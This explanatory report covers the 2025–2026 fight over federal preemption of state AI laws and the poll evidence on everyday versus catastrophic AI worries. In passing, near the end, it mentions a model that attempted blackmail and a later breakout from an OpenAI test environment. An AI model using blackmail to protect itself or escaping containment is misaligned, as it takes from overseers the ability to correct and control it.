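People who wanted rules on AI in 2025 mostly had to ask their state legislature, because Congress had passed no general law on the subject. Republicans in Congress, and later President Trump, pushed for preemption, meaning federal law or policy that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Congress's repeated refusal to pass it mattered a good deal, because a valid act of Congress overrides conflicting state laws but a president can't override them alone, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) explains.

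On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause set no federal rules to replace them. State legislatures were then considering more than 1,000 AI bills, according to *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (Tene, 2025). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but admitted in June that she hadn't known the clause was in it.

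Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect federal money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. States could keep regulating AI if they gave up the grants. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that this created a new problem, because some Republican senators valued both the grants and their own states' AI laws.

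Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with a large music industry and a law against AI imitations of singers' voices, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz and then withdrew from the deal. On 1 July she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other senators who had been willing to support him voted for removal once he had lost.

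The House vote on the final bill was much closer, at 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Two more Republican defections would have produced a tie and defeated the president's main legislation. Greene had threatened to vote no if the moratorium stayed in, according to Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium from Trump agenda* (2025).

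### Who opposed the moratorium, and why

Child-safety groups were among the first to organize. In May, Common Sense Media (2025) and three other groups led a coalition of 77 organizations against the moratorium. One of the four, the youth organization Encode, had backed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The moratorium would also have blocked laws that state attorneys general enforce. That month, the attorneys general of 40 states and territories, from both parties, sent congressional leaders a letter opposing it, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*.

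In June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states wrote that the moratorium would wipe out protections for patients, consumers, artists and other creators (Poynter, 2025). Labor unions wanted states to keep the power to limit how employers use AI to manage and replace workers. The few Republican senators who first broke with their party raised concerns about jobs, deepfakes and states' rights (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025). Populists such as Steve Bannon, who later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, saw the moratorium as a favor to technology companies they distrusted.

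Groups concerned with catastrophic risk joined the opposition because the states were the only American governments that might regulate the most powerful models if Congress didn't.

The moratorium threatened every kind of state AI law at once, so these groups could oppose it without agreeing on which danger was worst. They would have struggled to write a law together, since a songwriter wants control over a voice, while someone worried about superintelligence may want to limit how much computing power a company can use.

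### The case for one set of rules

The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters had a serious argument about cost. If working out and following each state's rules costs a company $50,000, complying with different rules in 20 states would cost $1 million. Meta could easily afford that, but it could bankrupt a start-up with $3 million in the bank. The rules could also conflict, so that no single product was legal everywhere.

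Another complaint is that a large state can regulate the whole country. A company usually trains one model for everyone, so if California restricts the training, people in Texas get the restricted model without having voted for the restrictions. Supporters also argued that delays would help China. Trump later wrote that America needed "only One Rulebook" to stay ahead, and that 50 states' approval processes would destroy AI "in its infancy" (LexisNexis (2025)).

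However, the moratorium contained no federal rules to replace the state laws. Supporters expected Congress to write them eventually, but in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, Public Citizen's Ilana Beller pointed out that Congress had failed for years to pass meaningful technology legislation. The figure of 1,000 bills also overstates the burden, since most bills never become law. Many of the laws at risk had little to do with the race against China. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, lists a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users, and bans in several states on AI-generated child pornography.

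The claim that conflicting state rules would burden small companies is a good argument for a national standard, but not for ten years with neither state enforcement nor a federal law.

### One pollster, two opposite majorities

Both sides cited polls to claim public support. The industry lobby group TechNet paid for the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), which found 71% in favor of a single national policy. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) found 59% against the moratorium. Two progressive groups opposed to preemption also commissioned polls: Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) and Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026).

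| Sponsor and date | What respondents considered | For a national policy or a block on states | For state laws or against a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year block in the budget bill | 25% | 59% |
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Ten-year block by Congress | 18% | 55% |
| Demand Progress, Nov. 2025 | Whether states may make AI laws | 35% | 52% |
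| Tech Oversight Project, Dec. 2025 | Whether states may make AI laws, after Trump's order | 24% | 57% |

Morning Consult ran both the TechNet and Tech Oversight polls, and both sampled registered voters. They differed mostly in their questions. TechNet offered respondents a national policy, which the moratorium didn't include, and gave no "not sure" option. Support in its poll rose to 76% after a series of questions about start-ups, conflicting laws and China. Tech Oversight asked whether the government should prohibit states from legislating.

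People can want a national standard and oppose blocking state AI laws without contradicting themselves. When Demand Progress asked people to choose between two kinds of federal standard, 53% chose a minimum that states could add to, and 34% chose a single standard that states couldn't add to.

### SB 53 and the industry's money

California kept legislating on AI after the Senate vote. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the 2025 state law aimed most directly at catastrophic risk. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident, a much lower threshold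 than a threat to humanity.

SB 53 is fairly modest. It makes companies disclose how they handle danger, but doesn't let California stop them from releasing a dangerous model. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the start-up in the example above wouldn't face them. Most other state AI laws of 2025, including California's law on companion chatbots, dealt with everyday harms. New York passed a law on frontier models in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with what an Anthropic lobbyist called "the strongest AI safety bill" yet (GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026)).

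The industry prepared for more of these fights by raising money for elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political spending group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up separate groups to support friendly candidates in state elections. In November two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic later gave it $20 million.

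The sums show how much the companies cared about state laws and lawmakers, but they are poor evidence of voters' concerns.

### From the defense bill to an executive order

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked into adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Institute for Family Studies' *New poll shows Americans overwhelmingly oppose federal preemption of state AI regulations*). That attempt failed too. A draft executive order leaked around the same time, and the White House seemed to shelve it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

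Trump signed the order on 11 December, after populists in his own movement tried and failed to shape it at the last minute, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). He couldn't cancel state laws, so he used the order to pressure states. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue them and the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Wiener promised to fight the administration in court.

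The order also called for a proposed federal law that would leave in place state child-safety laws and most state rules on data center infrastructure. Child safety and data centers were two of the subjects that angered voters most.

### What happened in 2026

The pressure had some effect before any judge ruled on it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The suits may not be the only reason for the change, since Governor Jared Polis had had doubts about the original law ever since he signed it. In August the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon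 Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)).

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years but required audits of frontier companies. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer advocates also objected.

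By November the leading bill was the same pair's FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and enforce their general laws. This could split the 2025 coalition, because child-safety groups would keep most of what they fought for, while states would lose authority over the areas that laws like SB 53 cover. Trahan has since called for "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one, though someone would have to decide which laws qualify.

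Many state officials would welcome the right federal law. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before leaving for the midterm campaign was a weak one on electricity costs. At the end of November Congress still hadn't preempted state AI laws, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January.

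### Republicans and Democrats reach the same level of concern

Republican and Democratic voters were unusually close on AI in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that in June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Since 2023, that share had risen five points among Democrats and fallen nine among Republicans. So the cross-party revolt against the moratorium came when Republican voters were less worried about AI than they had been two years earlier.

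In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. That trust seems to depend heavily on who is president. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), between 2024 and 2026 the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Some Democrats who defend state laws today may therefore feel differently about a federal standard under a Democratic president.

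Republicans opposed the moratorium by 50% to 31% in the Common Sense Media poll, which is more striking given their trust in Washington. Many also treat AI as an exception to their usual views on business. In the Demand Progress poll, 61% of Republicans worried that the government would regulate business too much, but 62% worried that it wouldn't regulate AI enough.

### An outlet for worries people already had

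The dispute probably did little to make people more worried about AI. In a Common Sense Media poll that finished on the day the House passed the moratorium, 93% of voters were already concerned about children seeing sexualized AI content. Pessimism in YouGov's polls rose between April and late June, while the Senate was negotiating. But it then stayed level through the defense bill and the executive order, when the news covered preemption as its own story rather than as one part of Trump's budget.

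Few people seem to have followed the fight closely. The Institute for Family Studies said Americans were unaware of the clause when the House passed it. It offered no measurement, but Greene's admission makes this easy to believe. About 60,000 people urged the Senate to remove the clause, or roughly one American adult in 4,500. Even after a pollster described the proposal, 27% of voters had no opinion in June, and 32% of Trump voters had none in November.

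The dispute gave people who were already worried about AI a vote in Congress that they could win or lose. A parent who feared chatbots had no obvious way to act on that fear before, but could now ask a senator to reject a clause in a bill. In the Demand Progress poll, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws, and 30% said they would be more likely. Such answers overstate how much an issue matters to voters, because the pollster has just brought it up and real candidates differ on many other things. A week after Trump signed the order, 44% of registered voters told Morning Consult that they had no opinion of Sam Altman.

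## Catastrophic or everyday worries: the evidence compared

The groups that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws never had to agree on which danger mattered most, but anyone explaining why Americans worry about AI needs a view on that. There are two main explanations.

One interpretation is that everyday harms moved the public, while catastrophic risk moved a small but well-connected audience. Nearly everybody has a job, a child or an electricity bill that AI could affect, or a phone that shows them fake videos, but few people have read a forecast of how AI might end the world in 2030. The readers of "AI 2027" or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* included a vice president and members of Congress. Fear of extinction therefore appeared in speeches and newspapers, which made it look more common than it was.

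The other explanation is that all the worries rest on one belief, that AI is becoming very powerful and nobody properly controls it. A father fears for his daughter's accounting career because he expects AI to do the accounts, and a mother fears chatbots because their makers can't always control them. The same belief makes superintelligence frightening, but neither parent needs to have heard of superintelligence to hold it. Each new lawsuit or layoff seems to confirm the belief.

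If everyday harms alone account for public concern, people should mostly name concrete harms when they explain their worry, and someone who fears unemployment should be only slightly more likely than anyone else to fear extinction. If the concern instead comes from an underlying belief about power and control, people should bring up control without prompting, and their worries should rise and fall together.

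### What people say in their own words

In June 2025, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,515 of them for the main reason, let them answer in their own words, and sorted the answers into categories:

| Reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share |
|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| It makes information less accurate | 18% |
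| People may not be able to control it | 17% |
| People will use it for bad purposes, such as scams | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% |
| Harm to the environment | 2% |

Some people gave more than one reason, and 16% gave none. Most answers about eroded abilities concerned AI making people dependent, lazy or less able to think. Only 2% of respondents mentioned lost social connection, although half of all adults agreed elsewhere in the survey that AI would make people worse at forming relationships.

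Job loss also scored low, which is surprising because 64% of Americans had told Pew a year earlier that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The later question was about risks to society as a whole, and some people may think of unemployment as a problem for the workers who lose their jobs. Others may have found it too obvious to mention.

The worry about control combines two smaller categories, "AI taking over" (9%) and "no control over AI" (8%). As many people brought up AI taking over as brought up jobs, which is some evidence that interest in catastrophe extends beyond a small circle. But 9% of the 57% is only about 5% of all adults, compared with about 15% who brought up eroded abilities.

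### What "loss of control" can mean

Respondents who wrote about control meant quite different things. One wrote that AI has "already surpassed human intellect", which a member of Pew's staff labeled a *Terminator* scenario. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a man in his sixties who thought society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He was complaining about government, and may have been thinking of fraud or unemployment as easily as extinction.

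Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the worry about control in these answers was partly discomfort at not being able to tell whether a person or a machine had made something. The 61% of Americans who want more control over AI in their own lives may mostly be thinking of features they can't switch off. Even "taking over" doesn't always mean seizing power, since people also complain that phones have taken over.

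Among people who see high risks, the share who were thinking of catastrophe could be close to 17% or only a few percent. Pew would have to publish people's actual answers to settle the question.

Yam was struck by how many respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and couldn't recall any film about a sinister smartphone. The films came out decades ago, so they don't explain why anyone would have started worrying in 2025, but they do show that someone can fear an AI takeover without having heard of "AI 2027". The small readership of that year's warnings is therefore weak evidence that few people share the fear.

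### When the pollster names the worry

Far more people express a worry when a pollster names it for them. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes a poll for Reuters that asked 4,446 adults about many worries between 13 and 18 August 2025. In that poll, 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and 67% expected AI to have consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control.

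Lange and Alper report for Reuters that 77% of those polled worried about AI causing political chaos, about two-thirds about people replacing human relationships with AI companions, and 61% about the electricity AI needs. The month before the poll, President Trump had posted an AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested, which never happened. GovTech reports that 58% feared AI could put the future of humankind at risk, while 20% disagreed.

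Fear for humankind came last of these six worries, but a majority still held it. The overlap with everyday worries must also be large. If 71% worry about jobs and 58% about humankind, then at least

71 + 58 − 100 = 29%

of Americans worry about both, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher.

People are much more likely to agree with a worry about AI than to bring it up themselves, and the gap is about as wide for job loss as for the end of humanity. In Pew's June survey, about 5% of adults brought up job loss and 5% brought up AI taking over. Two months later, 71% agreed with the worry about jobs. A skeptic could argue that people agree with almost anything a pollster suggests, so the 5% who brought up a takeover are a better guide to how many really fear it. But the skeptic would then have to dismiss fear for jobs on the same grounds.

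### Sixteen worries with something in common

How a worry ranks depends on which others are on the list. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study in which Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes tools for better reasoning, asked 403 Americans to rate 16 worries from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, governments using AI for authoritarian control third, and job loss fourth. Superintelligence was 13th, just ahead of low-quality AI content and romantic or other relationships with AI. The possibility that AI itself might suffer came last, and was the only worry with an average below 2 ("somewhat concerned").

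The list doesn't divide neatly into everyday and catastrophic harms, so the ranking doesn't clearly show that people worry more about everyday ones. AI surveillance by an authoritarian government, which few Americans have lived under, ranked third. Autonomous killer drones ranked sixth, and people handing more and more decisions to AI, a gradual way of losing control, ranked seventh. The definition of superintelligence began by calling it a "hypothetical scenario", which probably lowered its score. Many averages in the middle of the list were too close for their exact order to mean much. The list left out data centers and children's access to inappropriate content, so it doesn't show how those compare.

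The study's more useful result is that the worries go together. Someone who was very concerned about one tended to be concerned about the others too. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If all 16 worries correlated with each other to exactly that degree, the share of the variation in people's answers that a single common factor could account for would be

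(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 ≈ 51%

which is close to the 50% that Travis M. reports. If the worries had nothing to do with each other, the figure would be one-sixteenth, or about 6%.

Belief in powerful, uncontrolled AI would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to worry or a habit of giving the same answer to every question in a list. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that people see AI as part of an economic and political system that isn't working for them. They found more concern among women and people on lower incomes. Clearer Thinking's data only partly support this, since women were slightly more concerned than men but neither household income nor social class predicted a person's overall concern.

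A better test would be to ask people how capable they expect AI to become, then check whether their answers predict their worries about jobs, children and fake videos. One question in Pew's June survey comes fairly close. Kennedy and colleagues report that 36% of Americans thought people were making AI a smaller deal than it really is, while 21% thought people were making it a bigger one. This fits the idea that many worried people take AI's power seriously, though something can be a big deal without being dangerous.

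### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff see talk of machine takeover as a distraction from the power of AI companies.

Most of the public doesn't seem to see catastrophic and everyday AI risks as competing concerns. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,800 adults, who rated their agreement with several positions from −3 to +3. A statement that AI poses severe dangers averaged 1.2, and a statement of concern about problems such as biased algorithms and lost privacy averaged 1.4. People who agreed with the second statement also tended to agree with the first. Another version of the second statement, which put those problems ahead of more speculative harms, averaged only 1.0.

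Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Gilardi said the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

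The experiments partly support both explanations of public worry. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones, as the everyday explanation predicts. But headlines about catastrophe did raise concern among the people who read them. This suggests that such warnings have had limited effect on the public because few people see them, not because people dismiss them.

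Whittaker and Zuboff can also reply that the experiments measured how individual readers responded shortly after seeing a headline. Newspapers have limited front-page space and Senate committees have limited time, so a story about extinction could still displace one about market power, even if reading the first makes no one forget the second.

Clearer Thinking's study also tested whether describing a worry in more detail raises concern. Half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the other half also read a longer description with vivid examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on the five-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because everyone in the study had at least read the short definition, and naming a danger may raise concern much more than elaborating on it does. With about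 200 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

### Testing 18 messages against each other

The best evidence that extinction is a poor subject for rousing the public comes from a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The 1,063 participants each saw 15 sets of four randomly selected messages. From each set, they picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

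Suppose that one question shows these four messages, which are invented:

- **Jobs:** AI could replace you before you've paid off your student loans.
- **Children:** Chatbots are giving advice to lonely teenagers, and nobody is checking it.
- **Weapons:** AI could help a terrorist make a deadly virus.
- **Extinction:** AI could escape our control and wipe out humanity.

A participant sees four messages, about children, jobs, weapons and extinction, and picks the one about children as most compelling and the one about extinction as least. These two choices show the participant's preference in five of the six possible pairs. The message about children ranks above the other three, and the messages about jobs and weapons both rank above the one about extinction. Only the order of jobs and weapons remains unknown. The method also prevents participants from giving every message top marks, a common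 problem with rating scales.

Each participant saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times across all participants. A simple way to score a message is to take the percentage of its appearances in which people picked it as most compelling and subtract the percentage in which they picked it as least compelling. If people picked at random, both would be 25% and the score would be zero. A message picked as most compelling 40% of the time and least compelling 15% of the time would score +25 points.

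Messages about jobs performed best, followed by messages about children, which varied least with wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last overall. The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results are less uniform. It ranked worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. That age group was the least put off by talk of extinction, and general concern about AI had risen most among young adults.

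These scores are only relative, so some theme has to come last. Extinction could finish at the bottom even if messages about it would persuade 40% of the public to sign a petition and messages about jobs would persuade half. The test also doesn't show that people are indifferent to catastrophic risk as a whole. The claim that AI might end humanity scored poorly, but an AI-assisted weapon that kills millions would also be a catastrophe, and that theme scored higher than inequality and mental health.

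Trippenbach and colleagues had an interest in the answer, because they want a public movement that starts from concerns about jobs and children. They hope the resulting laws on safety testing, independent audits and legal liability will also reduce catastrophic risks, but admit that such a movement might get no further than age limits for chatbots. They use three ideas from psychology to explain why extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to what touches their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these shapes views of AI.

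The last of these ideas also fits badly with Clearer Thinking's results. In that study, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people say in various polls that they are concerned about losing control of AI. The three levels of concern are similar, and a gap appeared only when the researchers asked what would make people act. Someone may worry deeply about extinction and still see no point in a petition about it, while a petition to keep chatbots away from children has an obvious purpose.

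Even jobs may be a weaker rallying point than the scores suggest. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. When they talked about children, they kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The test took place eight weeks after the Raine lawsuit, so recent news may explain some of the strength of the children theme.

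A single sentence is also a hard test of an argument that takes a book to make. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares polled heard the argument for an hour. Among the 31 people who had heard a moderate amount about the subject beforehand, 39% raised their estimates of the risk and 10% lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But nearly half of the audience described their earlier exposure to the subject as "a great deal" or "expert level", which makes them a fair example of the small, well-connected audience in the everyday explanation.

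The four studies that compared worries used such different methods that their results look contradictory side by side:

| Study | What people did | Jobs | Takeover, superintelligence or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Explained in their own words why they rate AI's risks as high | 9% | 9% |
| Ipsos, August 2025 | Said whether they shared each worry | 71% | 58% |
| Travis M., October 2025 | Rated 16 worries from 0 to 4 | 4th of 16 | 13th of 16 |
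| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | Picked the most and least compelling reasons to act | 1st of 6 | 6th of 6 |

The more a study made people choose between worries or think about action, the less concern they showed about catastrophe. Few people seem to rank catastrophe as their top worry, but a great many worry about it alongside something else.

### 16 September 2025

On 16 September 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine told senators about the deaths of their sons, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale. The date is a natural place to compare public interest in the two subjects because both events coincided with the same other news, so a quiet week can't explain why one drew more interest than the other.

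The best evidence is the worldwide Google search data that Trippenbach and colleagues collected from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when the Raines sued OpenAI. Earlier peaks followed news of a Belgian man's death in April 2023 and of Setzer's in October 2024. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and had a smaller peak in August 2025. The smaller peak coincided with the surge in searches about suicide, so it isn't evidence of separate interest in extinction. The researchers report no peak for the book.

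Interest in the suicides was clearly greater, but the data are a poor test of the day itself. The surge came three weeks before the hearing, so it reflects the lawsuit. The data also stop in September, when the book's publicity had barely begun. Most people who heard about the book would probably have searched for its title or authors rather than "AI extinction".

News coverage is harder to compare because there is no similar count of stories about the two events, though both got plenty. The hearing followed a month of reports about chatbots and children, so editors could add it to a running story. Coverage of the book was mostly reviews, opinion columns and long interviews, which tend to draw people who are already interested.

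Besides involving a different kind of harm, the hearing also concerned deaths that had already happened, while the catastrophe in the book had not. Testing whether people care less about catastrophe itself would require comparing the suicides with an actual incident in which AI escaped human control. In September 2025 there had been nothing on the scale of the following summer's breakout from OpenAI's test environment.

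### A rise that came before the Raine lawsuit

The everyday explanation fits the spring of 2025 least well. In YouGov's polls, worry about extinction rose from 37% in March to 43% in late June, before the Raine lawsuit, the report on Meta's rules or the launch of Sora.

The polls don't suggest that Setzer's death contributed to the later rise in concern. About six weeks after his mother sued in October 2024, YouGov found 36% worried about extinction, slightly fewer than the previous spring. They don't suggest that people's fear for their own jobs drove the rise either, since the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their industry was much lower in June 2025 than in August 2024.

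General pessimism is a better candidate. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 40% to 47% over the same months, and since worries about AI go together, some of that increase should have spilled over into worry about extinction. Suppose that 61% of people who expect harm to society worry about extinction, compared with 21% of everyone else. These two figures are invented, but they reproduce the March result:

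- **March:** 0.40 × 61% + 0.60 × 21% = 37%
- **June:** 0.47 × 61% + 0.53 × 21% ≈ 40%

On these assumptions, growing pessimism, whatever its cause, would account for about half of the six-point rise. The other half would need a cause specific to extinction, such as "AI 2027", Anthropic's account of a model that attempted blackmail, or how quickly chatbots were improving. But people could also have become pessimistic about society because they had begun to fear for humanity.

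Rethink Priorities found about the same level of agreement that AI poses severe dangers in its survey of February to April 2025 as it had the previous summer. If opinion did shift, it probably shifted after most of those interviews, which is consistent with YouGov's figures and with a cause in April, May or June.

Neither explanation fits the months after August well. If stories about children, fake videos and lost jobs had been making people fear extinction, the share who feared it should have risen well above 43% during the autumn. It was only 45% the following spring, even though the book and the Statement on Superintelligence had also come out.
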